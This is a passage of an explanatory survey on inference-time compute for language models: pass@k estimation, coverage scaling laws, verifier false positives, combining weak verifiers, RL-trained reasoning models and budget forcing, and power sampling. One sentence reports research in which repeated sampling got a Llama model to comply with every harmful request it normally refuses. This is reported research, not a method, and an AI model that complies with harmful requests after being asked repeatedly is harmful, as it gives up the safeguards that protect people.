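Measuring pass@k takes some care. The obvious shortcut is to measure a model's success rate on a problem and put it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this gives results that are consistently too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) derives an estimate without this bias, which Brown and colleagues also used. The researcher runs the model *N* times on a problem, with *N* at least as large as *k*, and counts the correct attempts, *c*. The estimate for that problem is

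pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *N*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn from the *N* without repeats, are all failures. Averaging over the problems gives the coverage of the benchmark.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and one is right. For k = 5, the formula gives 50%, because five attempts chosen at random from the ten will include the right one half the time. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For k = 10, the formula gives 100%, because all ten attempts are included, and the shortcut gives 65%.

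### Why returns shrink

On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but coverage over a whole benchmark rises far more slowly. Iyengar (2026) gives an example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* using data from Brown's team. The smaller Llama model gets 27% of its attempts on MATH right. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts per problem would cover 96% of them. Calculated from the measured success rate on each problem, coverage is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

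After many attempts, then, the problems that remain are the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, works out what this implies. Let *p* be the model's success rate on a problem, and suppose that among very hard problems the density of *p* is close to c·p^(α−1), where *c* and *α* are positive constants. The average share of problems missed after *n* attempts is the chance of *n* failures, averaged over all problems:

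misses(n) ≈ ∫ (1 − p)^n · c · p^(α−1) dp ≈ c · Γ(α) · n^(−α)

The second step replaces (1 − p)^n with e^(−np), which is accurate for small *p*, and Γ(α) is a fixed number once *α* is known. Each problem's failures fall exponentially, but their average falls only as a power of *n*. Schaeffer's team also proves the reverse: under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law only if the success rates near zero are distributed in this way. (Strictly, the law applies to the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost the same as the share of misses once coverage is high.)

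If α = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of problems missed, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50. So if 100 attempts miss 20% of the problems, 1,000 will miss 10%, 10,000 will miss 5% and 100,000 will miss 2.5%. The first 900 extra attempts per problem add 10 points of coverage and the next 9,000 add 5, so an attempt in the second batch adds, on average, a twentieth as much coverage as one in the first.

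The exponent differs by model and task. In Brown's MATH results, the share of problems missed fell from 17.1% to 1.6% as samples increased a hundredfold. That gives an exponent of about 0.5, but the figure is rough because only two problems remained unsolved. Some curves don't follow a power law. Schaeffer's team also studied repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. One Llama model complied with every request within the budget, and its curve rose faster than any power law because none of the requests was extremely hard. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, also derives a power law from a simple statistical model of memorisation.

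These regularities make coverage fairly predictable. Brown's thesis reports an average error of 3.84% when forecasting coverage at 10,000 attempts from 1,000 attempts. On artificial data where Schaeffer's team knew the true exponent, fitting the distribution of success rates took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the inference compute to reach the same accuracy as fitting the coverage curve.

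A forecast can't show whether the last few problems have a tiny success rate or none. Iyengar looked at 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Of these issues, 67 were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems, including 26 that no system solved.

### Coverage from guessing

Some coverage comes from lucky guesses. On MATH and GSM8K, a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. If the answer is a whole number below 100, a model that guesses evenly among those numbers will be right once in a hundred attempts on average, so 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include the right number many times.

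This probably explains a good part of the most surprising result in Brown's paper. Pythia-160M, which has about a thousandth as many weights as the largest GPT-3 model, scored 0.27% on MATH with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. The model probably can't do more than half of these problems in any useful sense. Models in the same series solved nothing on CodeContests, which requires working programs that can't realistically be guessed.

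Guessing seems to matter much less for a stronger model. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led the smaller Llama 3 model to the listed answer on GSM8K, and 96 were sound. On the five hardest problems, where at most one attempt in ten was right, 11 of the 15 chains they read were sound and one was wrong. The other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was incorrect. So a good verifier would have had sound solutions to choose from, at least on problems as easy as those in GSM8K. Coverage on tasks with short answers is still best treated as an upper limit, especially for weak models and thousands of attempts.

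### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt had already shown in June 2024 that repeated sampling could work well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that come with their own check. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt to carry out the rule.

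GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 programs, guided by long prompts with handwritten examples of careful reasoning. Greenblatt's scaffold ran them on the example pairs and selected the twelve most promising. It showed GPT-4o each one's actual and expected outputs, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The scaffold then ran the programs that got every example right on the new grid and submitted their three most common outputs.

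The system solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public test set, compared with 34% for the best earlier result on a similarly hard set. With no other change, each doubling of the number of attempts added about 3 points. At 1,024 attempts, better prompts and clearer text descriptions of the grids raised the score from 25% to 30%. Pooling about 5,000 attempts brought it to 37%, and the round of corrections, which used 3,000 attempts that each started from a visible error, added the remaining 13 points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken about 100,000 attempts from scratch, some 95,000 more than the system used.

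The example pairs are part of the puzzle, so any solver may use them, unlike the hidden tests in SWE-bench. They are also a fairly strict check, since a wrong program seldom reproduces three whole grids by accident. The result has a standard error of 5 points because there were only 100 puzzles. Allowing three submissions makes it easier to guess part of the answer to some puzzles, such as which of two colours to use, but the score was still 48% with two submissions. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on these puzzles, credits Greenblatt with 43% for a version that used 2,048 programs per puzzle.

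The method took six days to develop and used over a thousand times more computation per puzzle than earlier work. Greenblatt extrapolated that reaching 70% would have taken about two million attempts per puzzle. Later systems that used reasoning models scored much higher, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argues that GPT-4 could not have matched those results with any amount of extra compute.

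### Spending by difficulty

Giving every problem the same number of attempts wastes compute, because easy problems need few and some hard ones stay unsolved after any number. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how to adapt the method to the problem, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems.

The researchers tested two ways of using extra compute. The model could repeatedly revise its answer, or it could produce many candidates for a scorer to choose from. The scorer rated each step of a solution, so it could also guide a search through partial solutions. To measure difficulty, the researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five levels by the share of correct answers. In a more realistic version, they sorted by the scorer's average rating, which doesn't require an answer key. For each level,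 they found the best strategy on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

Revision tended to work better on easier questions, where the first answer usually takes the right approach. Harder questions, which may need a different approach, tended to gain more from independent attempts or search. Choosing the strategy by question difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute.

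Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The small model with extra inference compute often did better on questions it could already solve some of the time. The larger model did better on hard questions when the models had to answer a great many of them, because the small model's extra attempts use compute on every question. Extra attempts made almost no difference on the hardest questions.

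The fourfold saving excludes the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 samples per question, whereas the most parallel samples used in the study was 512, according to Brown's thesis. Snell and colleagues note that a system could reuse those samples to answer the question, but they didn't test a way to estimate difficulty with less compute. They also trained their models to revise answers and score steps, because prompting alone didn't produce these skills. The result is therefore stronger evidence that compute should be allocated by difficulty than that a user could get the same saving from an unmodified model.

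### False positives set a ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated sampling does not let a weak model match a strong one if the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer. By late 2024, results like those above had raised hopes that a weak model could do so by retrying until its answer passed the tests.

Say that a model is right with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the verifier accepts a share *t* of right attempts and a share *f* of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

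t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If p = 0.1, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If p = 0.01, it accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and only 17% are right. Iyengar gives the formula for a limited number of attempts: the share above, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. This table applies it to the example:

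| Attempts | p = 0.1: coverage | p = 0.1: returned answer is right | p = 0.01: coverage | p = 0.01: returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | 17% |

With few attempts, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. It falls behind as the number of attempts grows, because coverage keeps rising after the quality of the returned answers stops improving.

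Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, but counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests. They collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using models that ranged from Cohere's small Command Light to GPT-4o.

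The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model can't catch up with GPT-4o by repeated sampling, however many samples it draws. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

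The team examined ten of these false positives and found that common faults were logical errors, mishandling of unusual inputs and slowness. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. False positives were also worse code in other ways, such as how well they followed the naming style specified in the prompt.

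Iyengar repeated the analysis and got what looks like the opposite result, with the verifier's error rate rising from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But the two studies measured different things. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is higher for the strong model because its mistakes are subtler. The strong model also makes far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its accepted programs can still be wrong. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong at these error rates, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

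### How many attempts are worth making

A wrong answer that looks right can do more damage than no answer, for example when a hidden bug reaches customers. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored a correct program as 1, no accepted program as 0, and a false positive as a penalty of between 0 and 8. The number of attempts with the best average score, without counting computation, was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model.

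Stopping early helps because problems differ in difficulty, even though each attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same verifier as above and a penalty of 4 for each false positive. An accepted answer is right 95% of the time on an easy problem and 17% of the time on a hard one, so it is worth 0.76 on average in the first case and −3.2 in the second. Two attempts give the best average result, because the verifier accepts an answer to most of the easy problems but few of the hard ones. With five or more attempts, the average result is worse than not trying at all, because the verifier accepts more wrong answers to the hard problems.

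The best number of attempts varied a lot between models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify why. For Code Llama and the Command models, false positives accumulated slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. The study covers only short programming tasks, so the figure of 10 may not apply to other tasks. However, best-of-n with a scorer levels off at a similar point. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) analysed 185 sets of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* and found that the typical accuracy curve came within about 3 points of its highest value by the tenth attempt.

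### Verifiers with fewer false positives

The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues agree that proof checkers meet this condition. Any proof that Lean accepts is valid, so *f* is zero no matter how weak the model is. If the checker rejects some correct proofs, the model only needs more attempts. With p = 0.01 and a checker that rejects half of the correct proofs, 1,000 attempts would still produce an accepted proof 99.3% of the time. Someone must also state the problem correctly in the formal language, because the checker guarantees only that the proof fits the statement.

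Where no such checker exists, combining several imperfect ones can greatly raise the limit on accuracy. In the example with p = 0.01, the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, and only 17% of the answers it accepted were right. If a second verifier is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, only 0.25% of wrong answers will pass both, and 80% of the accepted answers will be right.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system built on this idea that combines 33 open reward models and language models acting as judges. Some are much better than others, so simply averaging their scores works poorly. Weighting each model's scores by its accuracy would normally require thousands of answers that people have marked right or wrong.

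Weaver estimates the weights from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the share of attempts that are right, and let verifier *i* accept a share *a_i* of the right ones and *b_i* of the wrong ones. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of attempts that both accept is

a_i · a_j · π + b_i · b_j · (1 − π)

Weaver can count how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same attempts and how often each verifier accepts anything. It estimates π from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. Given π and three or more verifiers, these counts provide enough equations to estimate every *a* and *b* without further labels. Weaver uses these values to calculate how likely each attempt is to be right and returns the one most likely to be right.

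Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage with 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver recovered about 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 16% for the vote. With Weaver, a model that had not been trained to reason matched OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with one answer. Weaver used a lot of compute, because each of the 100 answers needed more than 30 verifier calls. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's judgements kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the compute needed for checking by up to 99.97%. But the small model was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so it would need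 new training for a new kind of task.

The gain may also be less general than the averages suggest. Iyengar reused the scores published by Saad-Falcon's team and found that picking the response with the highest Weaver score answered 86–93% of MATH-500 problems correctly, but only about 43% of 646 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Using one randomly chosen judge did better on the GPQA questions, at 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to justify testing a combined verifier on one's own task before relying on it.

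Combining verifiers helps least when they share the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. The problem can be worse when the verifier is the model that wrote the answer. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied models that start from a false premise about the task and write both the program and its tests, so the tests share the program's misunderstanding. With 64 candidate programs, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often selection missed an available correct program on HumanEval+, and reduced it by at most about 3 points on MBPP.

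Repeated sampling still helps newer models. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 67.0% of the issues with one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. Their system had the model criticise each candidate edit, discarded those it rejected, compared the rest in pairs several times and returned the one that won the most comparisons. This solved 76.4% of the issues without access to the hidden tests, which is 78% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved.

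That is a gain of 9.4 points for at least eight times the cost, from a model that started far higher than DeepSeek's did in 2024. The selector needs good information to achieve this. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3.6-27B, more of the surrounding code while it compared a fixed set of edits, the share of the gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

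If checking an answer takes as much compute as generating one, a user has to decide how to divide compute between the two. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging an answer. It recommends increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. In the version of this rule that Iyengar used, a user with ten times the compute would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

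Iyengar found that no fixed rule of this kind works everywhere. On MATH-500, using nine judges instead of one gave no useful gain, because the extra judges mostly repeated the first one's errors. On GPQA, the judges' errors varied more, and using nine added 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. Using a second model to produce some of the answers can also help less than expected, for a similar reason. The forecast gain from mixing Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on MATH was 5 points, assuming their failures were independent. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

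Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, starts with a pilot, typically 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks with known answers. It uses the results to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier is wrong and how far its mistakes repeat. It then predicts the success rate for each way of dividing the budget and picks the best. On tasks outside the pilot, some version of SPLIT always came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. The tests used existing public data. The pilot also requires tasks with known answers, which may be the hardest thing to get in ordinary work.

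A verifier can also lower the score when each problem gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt each. This fell to 25.1% when a language model screened the edits and rejected those it rated more likely wrong than right, because it rejected some correct edits and the agent had no second attempt. Strict screening was worthwhile with four or more attempts per issue. A simpler way to save resources is to stop as soon as the verifier accepts an answer. On CodeContests, this gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget, but used 5% to 25% less of it.

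## Reasoning models learn the tricks, from late 2024

Until 2024, users and scaffolds had to make a model reason step by step, check its work or start again. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1 that had learned to do much of this in training. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the new models a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompt.

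OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives few details of o1's training method, but it reports that the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%.

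### Rewarding the attempts that work

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It started from a base model and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The prompt asks for reasoning followed by an answer, but doesn't suggest how to reason.
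2. A program rewards each attempt by fixed rules. A mathematical answer has to match the known one, and code has to pass tests. The attempt also earns a reward for using the right format.
3. The program compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same problem. If attempt *i* has reward *r_i*, its "advantage" is A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation), taken over the 16 rewards.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. It limits how far one update can move the model.

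Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This happens about 85% of the time on a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, so the model learns mostly from problems it can already solve now and then.

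During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, although nobody had asked for that. It began to check results, go back over earlier steps and explore alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example it squared an equation twice, got an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait" several times and started again from the original equation. Such habits can spread because training rewards right answers. An attempt is more likely to end in a right answer if a check catches an error, so training makes the whole pattern, including the check, more likely.

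The habits may have come partly from the base model's training data. DeepSeek notes that this data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning. It then sampled new answers, used the good ones as further training examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Sampling many attempts and selecting the best had become part of training, which the developer does once.

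### What prompts and votes still add

This training is why step-by-step prompts now add little. Worked examples consistently lowered R1's scores, as they did Mathstral's. DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the answer format.

Voting remained much more useful. A majority vote among 16 attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. For o1, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score from 74% to 83%, and using a scoring model to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A vote among 64 had raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting improved o1's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond by less than a point.

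OpenAI saw the same thing in programming. It trained a version of o1 further on code and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Submissions chosen by tests and a scoring model earned 213 points, whereas random ones would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Training had improved individual attempts, but they still varied in approach and quality.

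### Appending "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, for 26 minutes on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team judged only 54% of the training solutions correct. They suspect that the model could already reason and that the examples merely activated the ability.

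They then controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, just before it answers. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it recounted and found three.

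Lengthening the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. GPQA Diamond rose by 3 points and MATH-500 by less than half a point. The gain flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. With two insertions, "Hmm" did as well as "Wait" on two of the three benchmarks and solved one problem fewer on the AIME.

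Whether forcing "Wait" into a model's text helps depends on what the model has already learned. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the trained version wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. But when the team used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" at certain kinds of places in the base model's text, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another insertion rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

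The team got far better results by letting the base model write but using the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain from training. In the successful responses they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" were rare. Training seems to teach a model when a check or a change of direction is worthwhile, which an instruction to "check your work" doesn't convey. However, just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered about a third of the gain.

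In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt, then tried budget forcing on it. Even with 64,000 tokens available, inserting "Wait" up to four times did not improve its score on the AIME, and added only 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on a programming benchmark.

Cutting the reasoning short was more useful. Without the extra training, and with the same 4,000-token limit, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on 96% of the GPQA questions, usually before giving an answer. Making it answer at that point raised its accuracy by 56 points. Guessing among four options would account for about 24 of them, so the model must often have done enough reasoning to answer correctly before it ran out of tokens. On the AIME, where guessing rarely works, the gain was 9 points.

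### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one kind of task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

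In their reasoning, the models reach the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details, apparently to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 resisted distractions better, but it tended to treat a trivial question as a hard one when the question looked like a famous paradox. It did better when extra distractions made the paradox less recognisable.

Longer reasoning also made models less accurate on a prediction task, where they shifted from sensible assumptions to relying on features of the data that only looked relevant. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this, so few-shot prompts can still help a reasoning model when the examples show which features matter.

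Gema and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In some tests they asked the model for more or less reasoning, which changes the length directly. In others they sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method is much less convincing, since a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this with s1, which was more accurate when its responses happened to be short. The most dramatic result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions, appeared only in the comparison of sampled responses. The decline for Claude Opus 4 appeared in both kinds of test.

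The same models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, so the harm from longer reasoning seems to depend on the task. That harm is a reason to choose a low effort setting for easy questions surrounded by irrelevant material.

These models date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones comes from other tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, before its extra training, kept improving on the AIME up to 64,000 tokens, where it reached 79%. On GPQA Diamond, a version trained with an 8,000-token limit reasoned for less than half as long and scored only 2 points lower. In the medical conversations described earlier, models from 2026 revised good answers into worse ones, which suggests that continuing too long can still harm newer models' answers.

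### Do trained models solve anything new?

Reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared the coverage of base models and their trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images.

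The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

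Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but makes its answers somewhat less varied. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did raise coverage at every number of attempts, presumably because that reasoning contained something new to the small model.

Lucky guesses are a concern here too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing would also favour the base model, because its answers are more varied. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. On the AIME, it had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6, not counting an ambiguous case. The AIME sample is tiny, but the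 same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing hardly helps.

Objections to the choice of tasks and the length of training are harder to dismiss. All the tasks called for a single reply, with no tools and no chance to learn from an environment. Most of the mathematical models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH problems. Increasing the attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, but not enough to change the result, and the team left open whether much longer training would. ProRL (2025) argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training with a curriculum.

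Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems, with 512 attempts per problem by each base and trained model. The "combined" rows show the method that borrows the trained model's tokens where the two models disagree:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
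| Qwen3-4B, combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, combined | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The base models caught up only at 256 attempts and barely pulled ahead. With that many attempts, random guessing would find a given answer 23% of the time, so some of their gains at high numbers of attempts may be luck.

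Comparing the models by number of attempts also understates the base model's efficiency. The trained 4B model's responses averaged about 6,500 tokens and the base model's about 3,250, so 256 base attempts used about as many tokens as 128 trained ones. With that many tokens, the base model covered 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 57.1%. With half as many, they covered about the same share. But a user gets this coverage only with a perfect verifier. Without one, nearly doubling the success rate of a single attempt is far more useful.

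The combined method had the best coverage at 256 attempts, although its lead over the 4B base model could be due to chance. It runs both models for every token, so it isn't a practical way to save compute. Still, the result suggests that the trained model's choices are useful beyond what its own coverage shows, and that a model could gain accuracy without losing so much variety.

### Power sampling

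If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour answers it could already produce, better sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. A model assigns any complete text a probability *p*, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Power sampling aims to draw each text with probability proportional to *p^α*. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

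Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, because they would have to add up *p^α* over every possible text. The method gets close to them by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the old and new versions and accepts the new one with the probability given below. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
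4. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The probability of accepting the new version is

min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

where *q(new | old)* is the chance that the rewriting step produces the new version from the old one. The *q* terms correct for the fact that rewriting itself produces some versions more often than others. A version that the model finds more probable usually replaces the old one, but a less probable one sometimes gets through, which keeps the process from settling on the first decent text. No verifier or answer key comes into it.

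Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, an answer can begin with A, which leads to one possible text with a probability of 0.40, or with B, which leads to three possible texts with probabilities of 0.20 each. B is the likelier opening, at 0.60 to 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares these two probabilities, giving 0.36 for B and 0.16 for A, so the model starts with A only 31% of the time. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each complete text and then adds up the results for each opening. A gets 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the model starts with A 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable solution over an opening that leads to many less probable ones.

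The results looked remarkable. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

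Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and beat it on code, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. But most of the gain on MATH-500 came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. This accounted for 19 of the 25 points here, and between 63% and 77% of the gain across the three models tested. The largest reported advantage over reinforcement learning, 60 points on HumanEval for Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor measure of power sampling, because reinforcement learning had lowered that model's score from 21% to 13%.

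The method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. The multiple is roughly N·T/(4B) for an answer of *T* tokens, with blocks of *B* tokens and *N* revisions per block. It grows with the length of the answer, so a 6,500-token answer with the same settings would take about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### A harder test, and faster versions

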